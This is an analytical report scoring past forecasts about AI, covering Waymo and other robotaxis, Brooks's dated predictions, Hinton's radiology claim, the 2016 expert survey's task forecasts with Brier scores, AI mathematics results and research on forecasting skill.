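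Tesla could build the million cars in Musk's forecast, but it did not have software that could drive them with nobody watching. In *AGI Has Been Delayed*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks quotes a May 2019 press report that described the million vehicles as cars with self-driving hardware. Brooks, who once ran MIT's AI laboratory and co-founded the company that makes Roomba vacuum cleaners, agreed with the investor Kai-Fu Lee to eat every Tesla robotaxi on the road on December 31, 2020. Brooks (2022) notes in *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01* that there were none.

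A list of industry forecasts that Brooks copied from a website in 2017 is a fairer sample than six embarrassing promises picked in hindsight, because nearly all its dates were still in the future. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) counts 20 predictions on the list. Eighteen had come due, and none of those had come true on time. His further claim that none has come true even late depends on his strict definition of driverless, but the finding that they missed their dates mostly doesn't.

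Missing all 18 is a terrible record, but it is weaker evidence about forecasters in general than it looks, because the misses are closer to one large mistake than to 18 separate ones. The companies were competing with each other, drawing on the same demonstrations and relying on similar technology, so if one of them underestimated how hard city driving was, the others probably did too.

### Where driverless taxis stand in late 2026

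Waymo, which grew out of Google's car project, operates in 15 US cities (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Its paid rides rose from 50,000 a week in May 2024 to 500,000 in spring 2026 (Oh, *Waymo's now serving more than 500,000 paid robotaxi rides every week*). Waymo reports that its cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a driver through June 2026, with 82 percent fewer injury-causing crashes than its benchmark for human drivers.

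Waymo has been less accurate about its own growth. In its *2025 year in review* (2025), the company said it was on a path to a million rides a week by the end of 2026. In mid-November a spokesperson still put the figure at over half a million, according to the forecasting site FutureSearch. The site considers a million highly improbable and expects the next official number to be around 650,000. If FutureSearch is right, the most successful company in the field will miss a target it set only a year ahead, though by a much smaller margin than the missed promises of the 2010s.

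Waymo has also had setbacks. On November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred it from the state's freeways after three of its cars drove into a closed construction area on Highway 101 and another tried to pass police officers who were slowing traffic. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in all its markets. Potter points out in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that this was the second halt in California within the year.

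The company has little competition in the United States. In the summer of 2026, Brooks wrote in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* that Amazon's Zoox still covered much smaller areas and that Tesla's taxis had an employee in a front seat or following in another car.

The forecast behind all the promises, that cars would be able to drive themselves, has largely come true within mapped-out service areas and with some human help. The forecasts of when driverless cars would be widely used were far too early, and no driverless service yet operates on the scale that Zimmer or Musk described.

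### Rodney Brooks and "no earlier than"

Brooks published his dated predictions on January 1, 2018, to temper expectations he considered irrational. He promised to grade them every year until 2050, and in the summer of 2026 he finished grading those dated before 2030. Few forecasters of the 2010s have reviewed their predictions so consistently.

He used three labels. "BY 2020" means that something will happen by 2020, "NET 2028" means no earlier than 2028, and "NIML" ("not in my lifetime") means not before 2050.

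A NET ("no earlier than") prediction can fail only if the event happens too soon. A forecast that driverless taxis will reach 50 big cities no earlier than 2028 is correct if they get there in 2028, in 2060 or never. A BY prediction can fail only if the event is late, and a forecaster who gives both dates has to be right about a window. Of the 18 entries in Brooks's table on cars, 15 have a NET date and three are NIML ("not in my lifetime"). Only one entry, a city center closed to human drivers by 2031, also has a BY date, and Brooks says it is in "grave danger".

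Someone who had written "no earlier than 2045" beside all 18 entries would have a nearly perfect record so far without knowing anything about cars, just as someone who predicts "no tornado" every day is usually right. Brooks also gave no probabilities, so nobody can compute a Brier score for him.

Brooks did take a position with his dates, however. In 2018 he predicted that even a restricted driverless taxi service would come to a major city no earlier than 2021. GM had promised one for 2019, and people called Brooks a pessimist. He was right, and GM missed its date. He also predicted that freeway lanes reserved for driverless cars would come no earlier than 2021, and garages where cars park themselves no earlier than 2023. Both forecasts held up because hardly anyone tried to build these things, and in 2022 Brooks asked whether he deserved credit for them.

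### The entry that Waymo may have beaten

Brooks predicted that no major US city would have a driverless taxi service with "arbitrary" pick-up and drop-off points before 2032, even in a restricted area. Waymo opened to the general public in San Francisco in 2024, eight years before that date. In January 2025 Brooks conceded that the service "looks and feels like" what he had described, but he didn't mark the prediction wrong, and he still left it open in his closing review.

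Brooks's main reason is that Waymo's cars can request help from remote staff, who can't steer but can tell a car to ignore a dead traffic light or turn left instead of right. He argues that everyone in 2018 understood "driverless" to mean that the cars would drive without human help, which reasonably describes what companies were promising. But his 2018 entry doesn't mention remote help, and when he spelled out the condition a year later, he ruled out a human driver in the vehicle or one "operating it remotely", which goes further than the help Waymo's staff give.

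Brooks wrote in January 2026 that remote staff are believed to step in to help the cars every few miles. Figures from California's regulator, which Hubbard (2026) analyzes in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, suggest that they help much less often. From July to September 2026, Waymo's remote team helped at 161,824 stops in the state, or 4.9 per thousand miles. That is about one stop every 200 miles, and about four for every hundred rides. The count may leave out questions that staff answer while a car keeps moving, but the true rate would have to be dozens of times higher to match Brooks's description.

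Brooks has a better argument about the drop-off points. Waymo chooses where to pick him up and rarely drops him at his house. In August 2026 it dropped him somewhere else even after he had spent more than 20 minutes on the line with customer support. A human driver would have gone to the door. Because the original wording includes "arbitrary", a strict judge could keep the entry open on this ground alone.

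Most outside judges would probably mark the 2032 entry wrong, and Brooks's own treatment of another entry supports that judgment. He had predicted that driverless taxis would reach 50 of the 100 biggest US cities no earlier than 2028. In his closing review he decided that services with remote helpers could count after all, because "the world has changed out from under me". This didn't change his verdict on that prediction, since he expected Waymo to be in about ten cities by the end of 2026 and saw no way for it to reach 50 in 2027. Counting such services for the 2032 entry would probably have made it a miss, but he didn't count them there.

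Brooks is open about his treatment of such cases, which he calls "hemming and hawing". But he introduced the category in January 2025, seven years after the predictions, when Waymo's success had made one of them look wrong, and resolution rules are meant to prevent that kind of change.

### Brooks on artificial intelligence

Brooks's AI table uses more BY dates, but several are for what people would say about AI rather than what it would do. Deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, was the dominant AI method by 2018. Brooks predicted that academics would grumble about its limits by 2017, and they had already begun to when he published the list. He expected the technical press to follow by 2018, and the popular press to start reporting by 2020 that "the era of Deep Learning is over".

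In January 2020 he admitted that the press had not quite declared the era of deep learning over. A year later he marked the prediction as fulfilled, on the grounds that outlets such as *The Economist* had accepted that deep learning had been oversold. That grade is generous, because a technology can be oversold without its era being over. Such a declaration would also have been wrong, since ChatGPT, a product of deep learning, came out two years after the deadline.

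Brooks also predicted that a "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027. In January 2022, he complained that all the candidates derived from deep learning, including the transformer, the network design behind large language models. If the field produced nothing else, he wrote, he would "probably have to give myself a bad grade". In the same post, less than a year before ChatGPT's release, he called the importance of large language models overrated. The field produced nothing else, but he now counts those models as the next big thing and gives luck some credit for the date.

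He doesn't always grade his predictions in his own favor. He had expected conversational agents with long-term context to be in use by 2025, and in January 2026 he said he had been too optimistic, because language models still needed some form of memory beyond the text they are given. A more lenient judge might have given him the point, since OpenAI had let ChatGPT draw on users' past conversations since April 2025. He also admits he was too pessimistic about how soon venture capitalists would want more from a startup than deep learning applied to a new problem.

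His robot predictions have done better. He said that before 2028 no robot would be able to help elderly people out of bed and onto the toilet, or carry a parcel from the van to inside the front door. By the summer of 2026 he had seen no convincing demonstration of either, and he now thinks 2028 was much too optimistic.

Overall, Brooks predicted deployment much more accurately than the executives did, but he was no better than many others at predicting what AI would soon be able to do.

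### Hinton and the radiologists

At a conference in Toronto in November 2016, Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists immediately because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years. He then said it might take ten. The ten years ended in November 2026.

Taken literally, Hinton's phrase "do better than radiologists" forecasts what the technology will be able to do. Stopping training makes sense only if hospitals will soon need far fewer radiologists, which is a forecast about employment. Hinton implied that second forecast when he added that there were already plenty of radiologists.

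The forecast about what the software could do came true early on single tasks, with CheXNet in 2017. Evidence from clinics has since become much stronger, especially for breast cancer. In MASAI, a randomized trial with more than 100,000 Swedish women, software sorted mammograms by risk and marked suspicious areas. Low-risk scans went to one radiologist instead of the usual two. This approach detected 29 percent more cancers than standard screening, and radiologists had 44 percent fewer readings to do.

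But reading scans in general means looking for thousands of possible findings. American regulators have cleared more than 700 radiology models, according to Mousa's article on why AI hasn't replaced radiologists, and about 60 percent of them deal with stroke, breast cancer or lung cancer. These conditions account for only a fraction of hospital imaging. Newer systems can draft reports on a wider range of images, but a radiologist still has to check and sign each report. Hinton was right if he meant that software would beat radiologists at some important readings within five years, but wrong if he meant that it would take over the reading of scans within ten.

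The employment forecast was wrong. In 2025, American hospitals offered a record number of radiology training places and had more unfilled radiology jobs than ever before. Mousa reports that radiologists earned an average of $520,000 that year, 48 percent more than in 2015, and that radiology was the second-best-paid medical specialty in the country. The Mayo Clinic, which has adopted AI more eagerly than most hospitals, had 55 percent more radiologists in 2025 than in 2016.

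High pay and unfilled posts are signs of a shortage, so following Hinton's advice would have done harm. American radiologists train for at least five years after medical school. If the programs had stopped taking new trainees in 2017, the country would have had almost no new radiologists from 2022 onward, when hospitals were struggling to hire them.

Hinton told the *New York Times* in May 2025 that he had spoken too broadly. He said he had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. That is a fair defense of his forecast about what software could do, and he may turn out to be right. But it doesn't justify his advice to stop training radiologists. Radiologists in the three-hospital study spent only about a third of their time on images, so software that read every scan perfectly would still have left them with most of their work.

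### Why deployment took so long

The two predictions failed at different stages. Radiology software could do impressive things on schedule, but hospitals were slow to hand work over to it. Driverless car technology was late, and in 2019 no company could run an unsupervised taxi service across a big city. Even after Waymo could, growth was slow.

Rare situations caused much of the trouble with driverless cars. On December 20, 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes a car would first request confirmation from remote staff. This safeguard had worked in smaller outages. This time the cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals, but they sent so many requests at once that the staff fell behind, and stationary taxis blocked intersections. Brooks describes a more ordinary failure from that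 November, when an empty Waymo tried three times to squeeze past a truck unloading a long pallet outside his house, while he stood in the road to hold the car back. Most human drivers would have understood the situation and turned around. Medical software has similar trouble with unfamiliar cases, as its drop in accuracy at new hospitals shows.

Regulators respond to such failures differently when a machine is driving. A person who drives into a construction zone may lose their license, but when three Waymos did so, California restricted the whole fleet because every Waymo runs much the same software. Cruise's accident with the pedestrian and its lack of openness about it led to the end of its service. In radiology, liability and stricter rules for software that works alone have kept a doctor involved even where a model reads scans well.

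Both jobs also include work that the forecasts left out. A taxi driver shuts doors that passengers leave open, cleans the seats, refuels the car and notices when something is wrong. Waymo employs people to clean and charge its cars, and pays gig workers around $20 to close a door or fix another small problem. Brooks points out that these costs reduce the savings from removing the driver, which were the main commercial argument for driverless taxis.

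Rising demand, by contrast, did little to delay the technology, though it helps explain why the employment forecast failed in radiology.

Physical services are also slow and expensive to expand. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks recalls a 1987 talk that showed a car driving itself on a freeway near Munich. He first rode in a Google car in 2012, and 14 years later he still considers Waymo's fleet tiny next to the number of cars in San Francisco alone. He thinks forecasters often confuse the pace of research, where improvements can arrive every few months, with the pace of deployment, which takes decades for hardware. That description fits the 2010s promises about cars well but fits ChatGPT badly, because software that runs on devices people already own can spread much faster than a fleet of taxis.

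Waymo has to expand one city at a time, with trials on closed courses followed by phased testing on public roads. In February 2026 Waymo (2026) announced that it had raised $16 billion to pay for expansion. Its revenue at the end of 2025 was running at about $350 million a year. In California it drove 18 percent more miles from July to September 2026 than in the previous quarter but gave 3 percent fewer rides, and 47.9 percent of its miles had no passenger aboard, as Hubbard calculates, so more cars don't automatically mean more customers. Even now that the technology works, the company allows plenty of time to enter a new market. It has announced a service in Toronto and hopes to carry its first riders there in 2028.

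## How accurately did AI researchers date technical milestones in 2016?

The researchers predicted roughly how many technical tasks AI would master within ten years, but were poor at predicting which ones. Their largest errors were in mathematics, where they expected results that arrived in 2025 and 2026 to take decades. They also gave even odds to each of two achievements by about 2021: machines folding laundry as well as a shop worker, and machines beating the best players of the video game StarCraft 2.

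Most of these researchers had no product to sell, and their forecasts are easier to score than the executives' promises about driverless cars because they gave probabilities for a fixed list of tasks.

### The survey

In May and June 2016, Grace and colleagues wrote to everyone who had published in 2015 at NIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. Of the 1,634 people they reached, 352 (21 percent) replied. About four-fifths of the respondents worked in universities. The invitation didn't mention the subject, so that people with strong views about the future of AI wouldn't be more likely to take part. Respondents had spent an average of 8.6 years in the field, compared with 11.1 for a sample of those who didn't reply, but seniority made little difference to forecasts of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI).

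The survey took about 12 minutes and covered 32 narrow tasks, from translating speech to winning at poker. Each respondent saw four tasks, chosen at random, and between 24 and 52 people considered each one. Half of the respondents estimated how many years until the chance of success reached 10%, 50% and 90%, and the other half estimated the chance of success within 10, 20 and 50 years. Many of the medians therefore rest on fewer than 25 answers, and the two versions of the question produced somewhat different forecasts.

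The survey counted a task as feasible if a leading lab could do it within a year, whether or not any lab wanted to. If a task became feasible in June 2026, a lab might not demonstrate it publicly until June 2027, so a "not met" verdict on a ten-year forecast is still provisional.

AI Impacts, the research group behind the survey, published the full medians in *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016). Among respondents who gave dates, the median forecast for 28 of the 32 tasks was at least even odds of success within ten years. The exceptions were winning the Putnam mathematics competition (35 years), proving publishable theorems (50 years), writing a bestseller (30 years) and deciphering a newly discovered language from a single translated document (20 years).

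For 15 of the 32 tasks, the median date for a 50% chance of success was exactly ten years away. The respondents may have been using "ten years" as a round number for "fairly soon." These 15 forecasts can't score well or badly at the ten-year mark, because a 50% forecast scores 0.25 whether or not AI has achieved the task.

### The score after six and a half years

Levermore scored all 32 tasks in February 2023. Because a lab might need a year to achieve a task, he compared what AI companies and researchers had shown publicly by then with the forecasts for a year earlier, five and a half years after the survey. He judged that AI had achieved 10 of the tasks, and thought the true number was very probably between 7 and 15. He estimated that the respondents had expected about 9.

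For the Brier score, he needed the probability that each task would be achieved within five and a half years, but the respondents had given only the dates for 10%, 50% and 90%. He used the highest of these probabilities dated within that period, or 10% if there were none. For example, the median respondent gave speech transcription a 10% chance within five years and a 50% chance within ten, so he scored it as 10%.

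His table contains enough information to redo the calculation:

| Probability after rounding | Tasks | Achieved by February 2023 | Sum of squared gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24 | 6 | 5.04 |
| 50% | 7 | 3 | 1.75 |
| 90% | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |
| All | 32 | 10 | 6.80 |

Dividing 6.80 by 32 gives 0.21, the score he reported. About 70% of the total comes from six tasks that AI achieved despite a rounded forecast of only 10%. They included writing simple Python programs, transcribing speech and answering open-ended questions. The rounding makes these forecasts look a little more pessimistic than they were.

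One copy of Levermore's *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”* (2023) still gives an outdated score of 0.19. According to a note in the LessWrong copy, he changed his verdicts on two tasks on March 3, 2023, which raised the score to 0.21. He changed StarCraft to "not achieved" and the task of explaining a computer's moves in a game to "achieved." The StarCraft change had no effect because its forecast was 50%, so the whole difference comes from one verdict, which shows how fragile a score based on 32 tasks is.

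Levermore tested the forecasts by changing them and recalculating the score. Making every forecast time 1.5 times as long raised the score to 0.26 or 0.27 (his post gives both), and dividing every time by 1.5 raised the score to 0.29. With a factor of 1.2, the scores were 0.25 and 0.24 respectively. Shuffling the forecasts randomly among the tasks gave 0.31. He concluded that the researchers had been fairly accurate about the overall pace and about which areas would move fastest.

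The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than these figures suggest. Under his rounding rule, the published table gives scores of 0.24 for dates 1.5 times later and 0.25 for dates 1.5 times sooner, so the original dates still do best, but by a smaller margin. The 0.31 came from one random shuffle, and the average over all possible shuffles is 0.27. Someone who knew that about a third of the tasks would succeed, but not which ones, could also have scored 0.21 by giving each task a 31% chance.

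Levermore called his verdicts somewhat subjective, said he had written the post quickly, and warned that accuracy over a few years might be weak evidence of accuracy over decades.

### What happened in mathematics

By February 2023, AI had achieved neither of the survey's two mathematics tasks. This was consistent with the respondents' forecast that AI had only a 5% chance of achieving each one within ten years.

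The easier task was to do as well as the best human entrants in the Putnam, a six-hour math exam for undergraduates in the United States, Canada and Mexico. The median respondent gave this a 10% chance of being feasible by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2051. According to the MAA's *Results of the 86th William Lowell Putnam Mathematical Competition* (2026), 4,335 students took the exam on December 6, 2025. The top score was 110 out of 120, and the median was 2.

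A system built by the startup Axiom solved all 12 problems. Axiom's *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026) reports that the system received the questions from an official proctor after each half of the exam began, and that it finished eight within the time limit. It wrote its proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. At least two other systems have since solved all 12, including the one in *LEAP* (2026), a theorem-proving paper unrelated to the forecasting panel of the same name. *LEAP* also found that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved none of the problems in Lean when it just wrote out proofs, even with 128 attempts at each. The successful systems let a model check its work and try again.

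The competition's own jury also graded AI entries written in ordinary mathematical prose. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), from an ETH Zurich group that tests language models on mathematics, reports that the best entry scored 86 percent, enough to place among the top three humans. The Putnam forecast was therefore about 25 years too late, and even the date by which researchers gave AI a 10% chance of success was more than five years too late.

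This would have been hard to forecast even a year ahead. The same group found that the best model available before the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high school students, scored just under 5 percent on it. On the 2026 contest, GPT-5.5 scored 98 percent. At the International Mathematical Olympiad, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind earned 35 of 42 points in 2025, and a model from the Chinese company RedNote earned the first perfect score by an AI in July 2026 (Chen, 2026, *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*).

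The harder task required a system to come up with theorems "publishable in top mathematics journals" and prove them "routinely and autonomously." The respondents who gave dates gave this a 50% chance of happening by 2066.

Liu's *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) traces how quickly AI approached that standard. In January 2026, models were solving minor open problems, some of which turned out to have been solved already in the literature. In February, eleven mathematicians released ten lemmas from their current research as a test called First Proof. OpenAI's system solved about five, and Google DeepMind's solved six. *First Proof Second Batch* (2026) describes ten new research problems, which the organizers gave to several systems around the end of May. The best model got six or seven right, according to Howlett's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* (2026).

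AI models helped solve famous mathematical problems in the same year. In May, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Liu writes that many mathematicians thought the result worthy of a top journal. In July, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used the company's model Claude to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939. In October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts with results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems its model had attempted. In November, Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, probably the best-known open problem in mathematics. He found the proof with Claude and released it in Lean, reportedly in about 17 million lines.

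These results clearly meet the "publishable" part of the task, and the October release comes close to meeting "routinely" and "autonomously." OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within days because of a sign error. The last clause, on generating the theorems, is more doubtful, because people had already posed most of these problems. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard said in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* (Roytburg, 2026) that machines were "abysmal" at asking questions, and that the questions they asked were boring, obviously true or obviously false.

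Buzzard gave his view in a July 2026 interview, and judgments about AI mathematics have been going out of date quickly. He also said then that AI could not yet produce a delicate 150-page proof. About a month later, Alpöge posted a 108-page manuscript that Claude had produced under his direction, on whether a six-dimensional sphere can have what mathematicians call a complex structure. A lab may also have until mid-2027 to show that a machine can choose its own theorems, if the one-year grace period in the definition of "feasible" applies. The task is best marked as doubtful, though a 5% chance was far too low for the part about proofs.

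### The score after ten years

The ten-year forecasts came due in mid-2026. The table below covers 14 of the 32 tasks. Its second column gives the year the median respondent expected the chance of success to reach 50%. The third gives the median chance of success within ten years, among respondents who answered that version of the question. The Brier score uses the third column without rounding.

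| Task | Even odds by | Chance within ten years | Outcome by late 2026 | Source for the outcome | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 70% | Met | Levermore | 0.09 |
| Beat the best humans at new levels of Angry Birds | 2020 | 90% | Doubtful, counted as not met | Levermore (2023 verdict) | 0.81 |
| Beat the best StarCraft 2 players from video of the screen | 2021 | 70% | Doubtful, counted as not met | Levermore (2023 verdict) | 0.49 |
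| Answer simple factual questions better than an expert | 2021 | 50% | Met | Levermore | 0.25 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | 2021 | 55% | Doubtful, counted as not met | Levermore (2023 verdict) | 0.30 |
| Translate as well as an untrained bilingual person | 2023 | 50% | Probably met | Own judgment; Levermore said not met in 2023 | 0.25 |
| Write a high school history essay that gets high grades | 2023 | 25% | Met | Levermore's comment on LessWrong | 0.56 |
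| Write simple, readable Python programs | 2026 | 50% | Met | Levermore | 0.25 |
| Transcribe accented speech in noise as well as a typical person | 2026 | 65% | Met | Levermore | 0.12 |
| Compose a song good enough for the US Top 40 | 2026 | 27.5% | Doubtful, counted as not met | Levermore (2023 verdict) | 0.08 |
| Assemble any LEGO set with general-purpose robot hardware | 2026 | 57.5% | Not met | Levermore (2023 verdict) | 0.33 |
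| Beat the fastest humans over 5 km with a two-legged robot | 2026 | 30% | Met | Beijing half-marathon, April 2026 | 0.49 |
| Match the best human entrants in the Putnam | 2051 | 5% | Met | Axiom; *Beyond Benchmarks* | 0.90 |
| Prove publishable theorems, including choosing them | 2066 | 5% | Doubtful, counted as not met | Liu; Roytburg | 0.00 |
| **Brier score (this report's own calculation)** | | | | | **0.35** |

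A score of 0.35 is worse than the respondents would have got by always saying 50%, and slightly worse than by guessing at random. They were close on the total, since their probabilities add up to 6.5 successes among the 14 tasks and the table shows eight, but they were wrong about which tasks would succeed. AI has achieved two of the five tasks they rated most likely and three of the five they rated least likely.

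Several of the verdicts need explaining.

- **Essays.** In early 2023, a history teacher gave a ChatGPT essay on the whaling industry 5 out of 9, a solid pass but not a high grade. After GPT-4 came out in March of that year, Levermore wrote that he thought it met the standard, though he hadn't looked closely.
- **Python.** The task supposed that the system would get only a description of a sorted list and some examples. Language models have read thousands of sorting programs during training, so a strict judge might object.
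- **StarCraft.** In 2019, DeepMind's AlphaStar outranked 99.8 percent of active human players on the game's official European server. But it didn't consistently beat the very best, and it received data from the game rather than video. DeepMind then moved on to other problems.
- **Angry Birds.** Few labs have had any reason to try. One of the richest could probably build a winning system within a year, in which case the task is feasible by the survey's definition.
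- **Laundry.** Several companies have shown robots folding clothes, but folding at the speed of a shop worker is much harder to establish from a demonstration video.
- **The song.** An AI-generated track topped Billboard's chart of country downloads in November 2025. That chart requires far fewer sales than the Top 40, and the wording leaves it unclear whether a song has to reach the chart or only be good enough to.
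- **The race.** In April 2026, a humanoid robot made by the phone company Honor ran a half-marathon in Beijing in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, several minutes faster than the human record. At that pace it would cover 5 km in about 12 minutes, which no human has done.

The score remains poor under different verdicts on the five doubtful tasks. Counting all five as met gives 0.36, because better scores on Angry Birds, StarCraft and laundry almost offset worse scores on theorems and the song. Choosing the verdict most favorable to the respondents for each task gives 0.26. Using the dates from the other version of the question, with Levermore's rounding rule and the verdicts in the table, also gives 0.36.

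The choice of tasks matters more, because the 14 include both mathematics tasks and several of the most confident failures, which make the respondents look worse than the full list does. If Levermore's 2023 verdicts still hold for the other 18 tasks, the Brier score for all 32 is 0.26, about the same as giving every task a 50% chance. The respondents expected about 13 successes on the full list, and there were 14. Some of the older verdicts are probably out of date. For instance, Levermore found in 2023 that no system could read text aloud well enough for an expert to mistake it for a voice actor, and computer voices have improved a lot since then.

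### Where the errors lie

The respondents were too pessimistic about mathematics and, to a lesser extent, writing, and too optimistic about games and manual work. Levermore had already found most of this pattern in 2023. Text generation and coding had progressed faster than expected and games and robotics more slowly, but mathematics was not yet ahead of expectations.

| Field | Forecasts | What happened |
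|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Even odds in 2051 and 2066 | Putnam 25 years early; proofs about 40 years early, if choosing the theorems doesn't count |
| Language and code | Even odds between 2021 and 2026 | On time or a few years early |
| Games | Poker by 2019, Angry Birds by 2020, StarCraft by 2021 | Poker on time; no clear success at the other two |
| Robotics | Laundry by 2021, LEGO and the race by 2026 | Race on time; laundry and LEGO late |

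The dates respondents gave for language tasks were more accurate than the probabilities. The median respondent who gave dates expected AI to write good school essays by 2023, which was almost exactly right, while those who gave probabilities saw only a one-in-four chance of this by 2026.

Respondents misdated the game milestones partly because they misjudged what researchers would choose to work on. The survey began two months after DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, when games were one of the most prominent tests of AI. A forecaster in 2016 could reasonably have expected the leading labs to keep working through harder games. Instead, the labs put most of their money into language models, and nobody seriously attempted some of the game tasks. Respondents were supposed to ignore such choices, but anyone scoring their answers has to rely mostly on what labs actually did.

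Robotics companies have good commercial reasons to work on folding laundry and assembling LEGO, so that excuse doesn't apply to those tasks. Handling cloth and small parts is hard for robots, and they can't learn it from the vast amount of text that made language models so capable. Running turned out to be easier, perhaps because it doesn't require gripping anything.

The respondents seem to have judged the difficulty of mathematics by how hard it is for people. Most students who enter the Putnam do badly, so it looked decades away, while almost anyone can fold a shirt. But a mathematical proof consists of symbols, and a computer can check a formal one with little computation and no risk, so a system can make thousands of attempts and learn from the successful ones. This explanation is easier to give now than in 2016, when no system could write a useful proof in ordinary language.

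The 2016 respondents didn't foresee language models, but this didn't make all their forecasts wrong, because they had dated many of the tasks those models made possible to the 2020s anyway. It affected their forecasts most where they expected tasks to require several separate breakthroughs. They gave dates as much as 43 years apart for essays, code and proofs, but a single general method produced all three within a few years of each other.

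### Truck drivers, shop assistants and surgeons

The survey also asked when machines would be able to do whole jobs. AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout* shows that the survey applied the HLMI standard to each occupation, meaning that "unaided" machines had to do the job better and more cheaply than people, whether or not anyone used them. Because these forecasts are about capability, the number of people still driving trucks doesn't show whether they were right.

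Grace and colleagues report that researchers expected AI to outperform humans at truck driving by 2027, retail work by 2031 and surgery by 2053. Each date is the year when the averaged forecast reaches a 50% probability. None of the three dates has passed.

| Occupation | 50% date in the paper | Median chance within ten years | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 2027 | 50% | Driverless freight on limited routes |
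| Retail salesperson | 2031 | 30% | Software does some of the tasks |
| Surgeon | 2053 | 5% | Robots do parts of procedures in experiments |

Truck driving is the milestone closest to being met. Aurora began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston without a human driving in 2025, and Waymo's taxis show that software can handle city streets too. But driving a few highway routes is a small part of truck drivers' work, which also includes backing into unfamiliar loading docks, securing cargo and dealing with breakdowns. People could also argue over "unaided," as with Brooks's "driverless," because such vehicles may still depend on remote staff. On a strict reading, the 2027 date will probably be too early.

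In retail, a chatbot can already answer a customer's questions and take an order, but the physical half of the job is difficult for machines in the same way as the laundry task. Forecasts for this job also varied a lot with where the respondents had studied. Grace and colleagues found that those who had been undergraduates in Asia put the 50% date ten years away, in 2026, while those who had been undergraduates in North America put it twenty years away. The earlier date has now passed, and machines still can't do the whole job.

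Surgeons seem safest from automation, as the respondents expected. In 2025, a robot at Johns Hopkins University carried out a central phase of gallbladder removal on pig organs without a human operating it. This is impressive but still far short of operating on living patients and handling whatever goes wrong.

If none of the three jobs is fully automatable yet, the ten-year forecasts for them have a Brier score of 0.11, much better than the 0.35 for the tasks. Three forecasts are too few to prove much, and low probabilities score well whenever the event doesn't happen. Still, the respondents were right to be more cautious about surgeons and shop assistants than about most of the narrow tasks. AI Impacts similarly argues, in discussing the survey's results, that a job such as "math researcher" should be automated later than the narrow task of proving theorems, because the job includes that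 task and much else.

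## Which forecasters were more accurate?

No group of forecasters did best on everything. Domain experts predicted AI progress more accurately than superforecasters, though both groups underestimated it. The two groups were equally accurate over a wider range of subjects. The strongest evidence about what makes a good forecaster comes from world politics, where psychologists could score hundreds of people on the same questions within months.

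### What made people good at forecasting politics

In the late 1980s, Philip Tetlock began asking political professionals to put probabilities on events up to five years ahead, such as a peaceful end to apartheid or the fall of Mikhail Gorbachev. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) reports that the professionals often had trouble beating simple statistical rules, or even chance. Tetlock also found that "foxes", who combine many smaller ideas, were less overconfident than "hedgehogs", who explain politics with one big idea.

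That study left open whether anyone could be reliably good at forecasting. In 2011 a US intelligence research agency set up a tournament in which five university groups competed to forecast world events. The Good Judgment Project, run by Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and others, won in each of the first two years. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the experiments the project ran during the tournament.

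The project randomly assigned volunteers to different conditions. Some took a 45-minute course in probability, which taught them to look up how often similar events had happened, average several estimates, extend trends and beware of overconfidence. Some worked alone, and others shared news and argued in online teams. A typical question was whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. Questions stayed open for 102 days on average, and people could revise their forecasts as often as they liked. The first superforecasters were the top 2 percent of forecasters after the first year, 60 people whom the project put into five elite teams.

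The table shows Brier scores from the second year, for questions that stayed open at least a month. Mellers and colleagues used Brier's original scale, which runs from 0 to 2, so the figures here are half of theirs.

| Forecasters | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.230 | 0.195 | 0.130 |
| Alone, probability training | 0.210 | 0.180 | 0.120 |
| Team, no training | 0.190 | 0.160 | 0.080 |
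| Team, probability training | 0.200 | 0.140 | 0.080 |
| Superforecasters | 0.125 | 0.095 | 0.035 |

In the middle weeks, training alone lowered the score by about 8 percent, and working in a team lowered it by 18 percent. People who had both scored 28 percent lower than untrained people working alone. Some of the "untrained" group had taken a different course the year before, so the true effect of training may be a little larger. Superforecasters' scores were about half those of untrained people working alone. They were as accurate in the first week of a question as the untrained people working alone were in the last week, when most of the relevant news had come out.

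Forecasters were assigned to training and teams at random, so the measured effects of both are fairly trustworthy. The superforecasters' lead is harder to interpret, because the project put all its top performers into elite teams and left none in ordinary ones for comparison. Part of the lead is clearly skill, because they didn't slip back toward the average in the second year, as they would have if luck had put them at the top in the first. But nobody can say how much they gained from working with each other.

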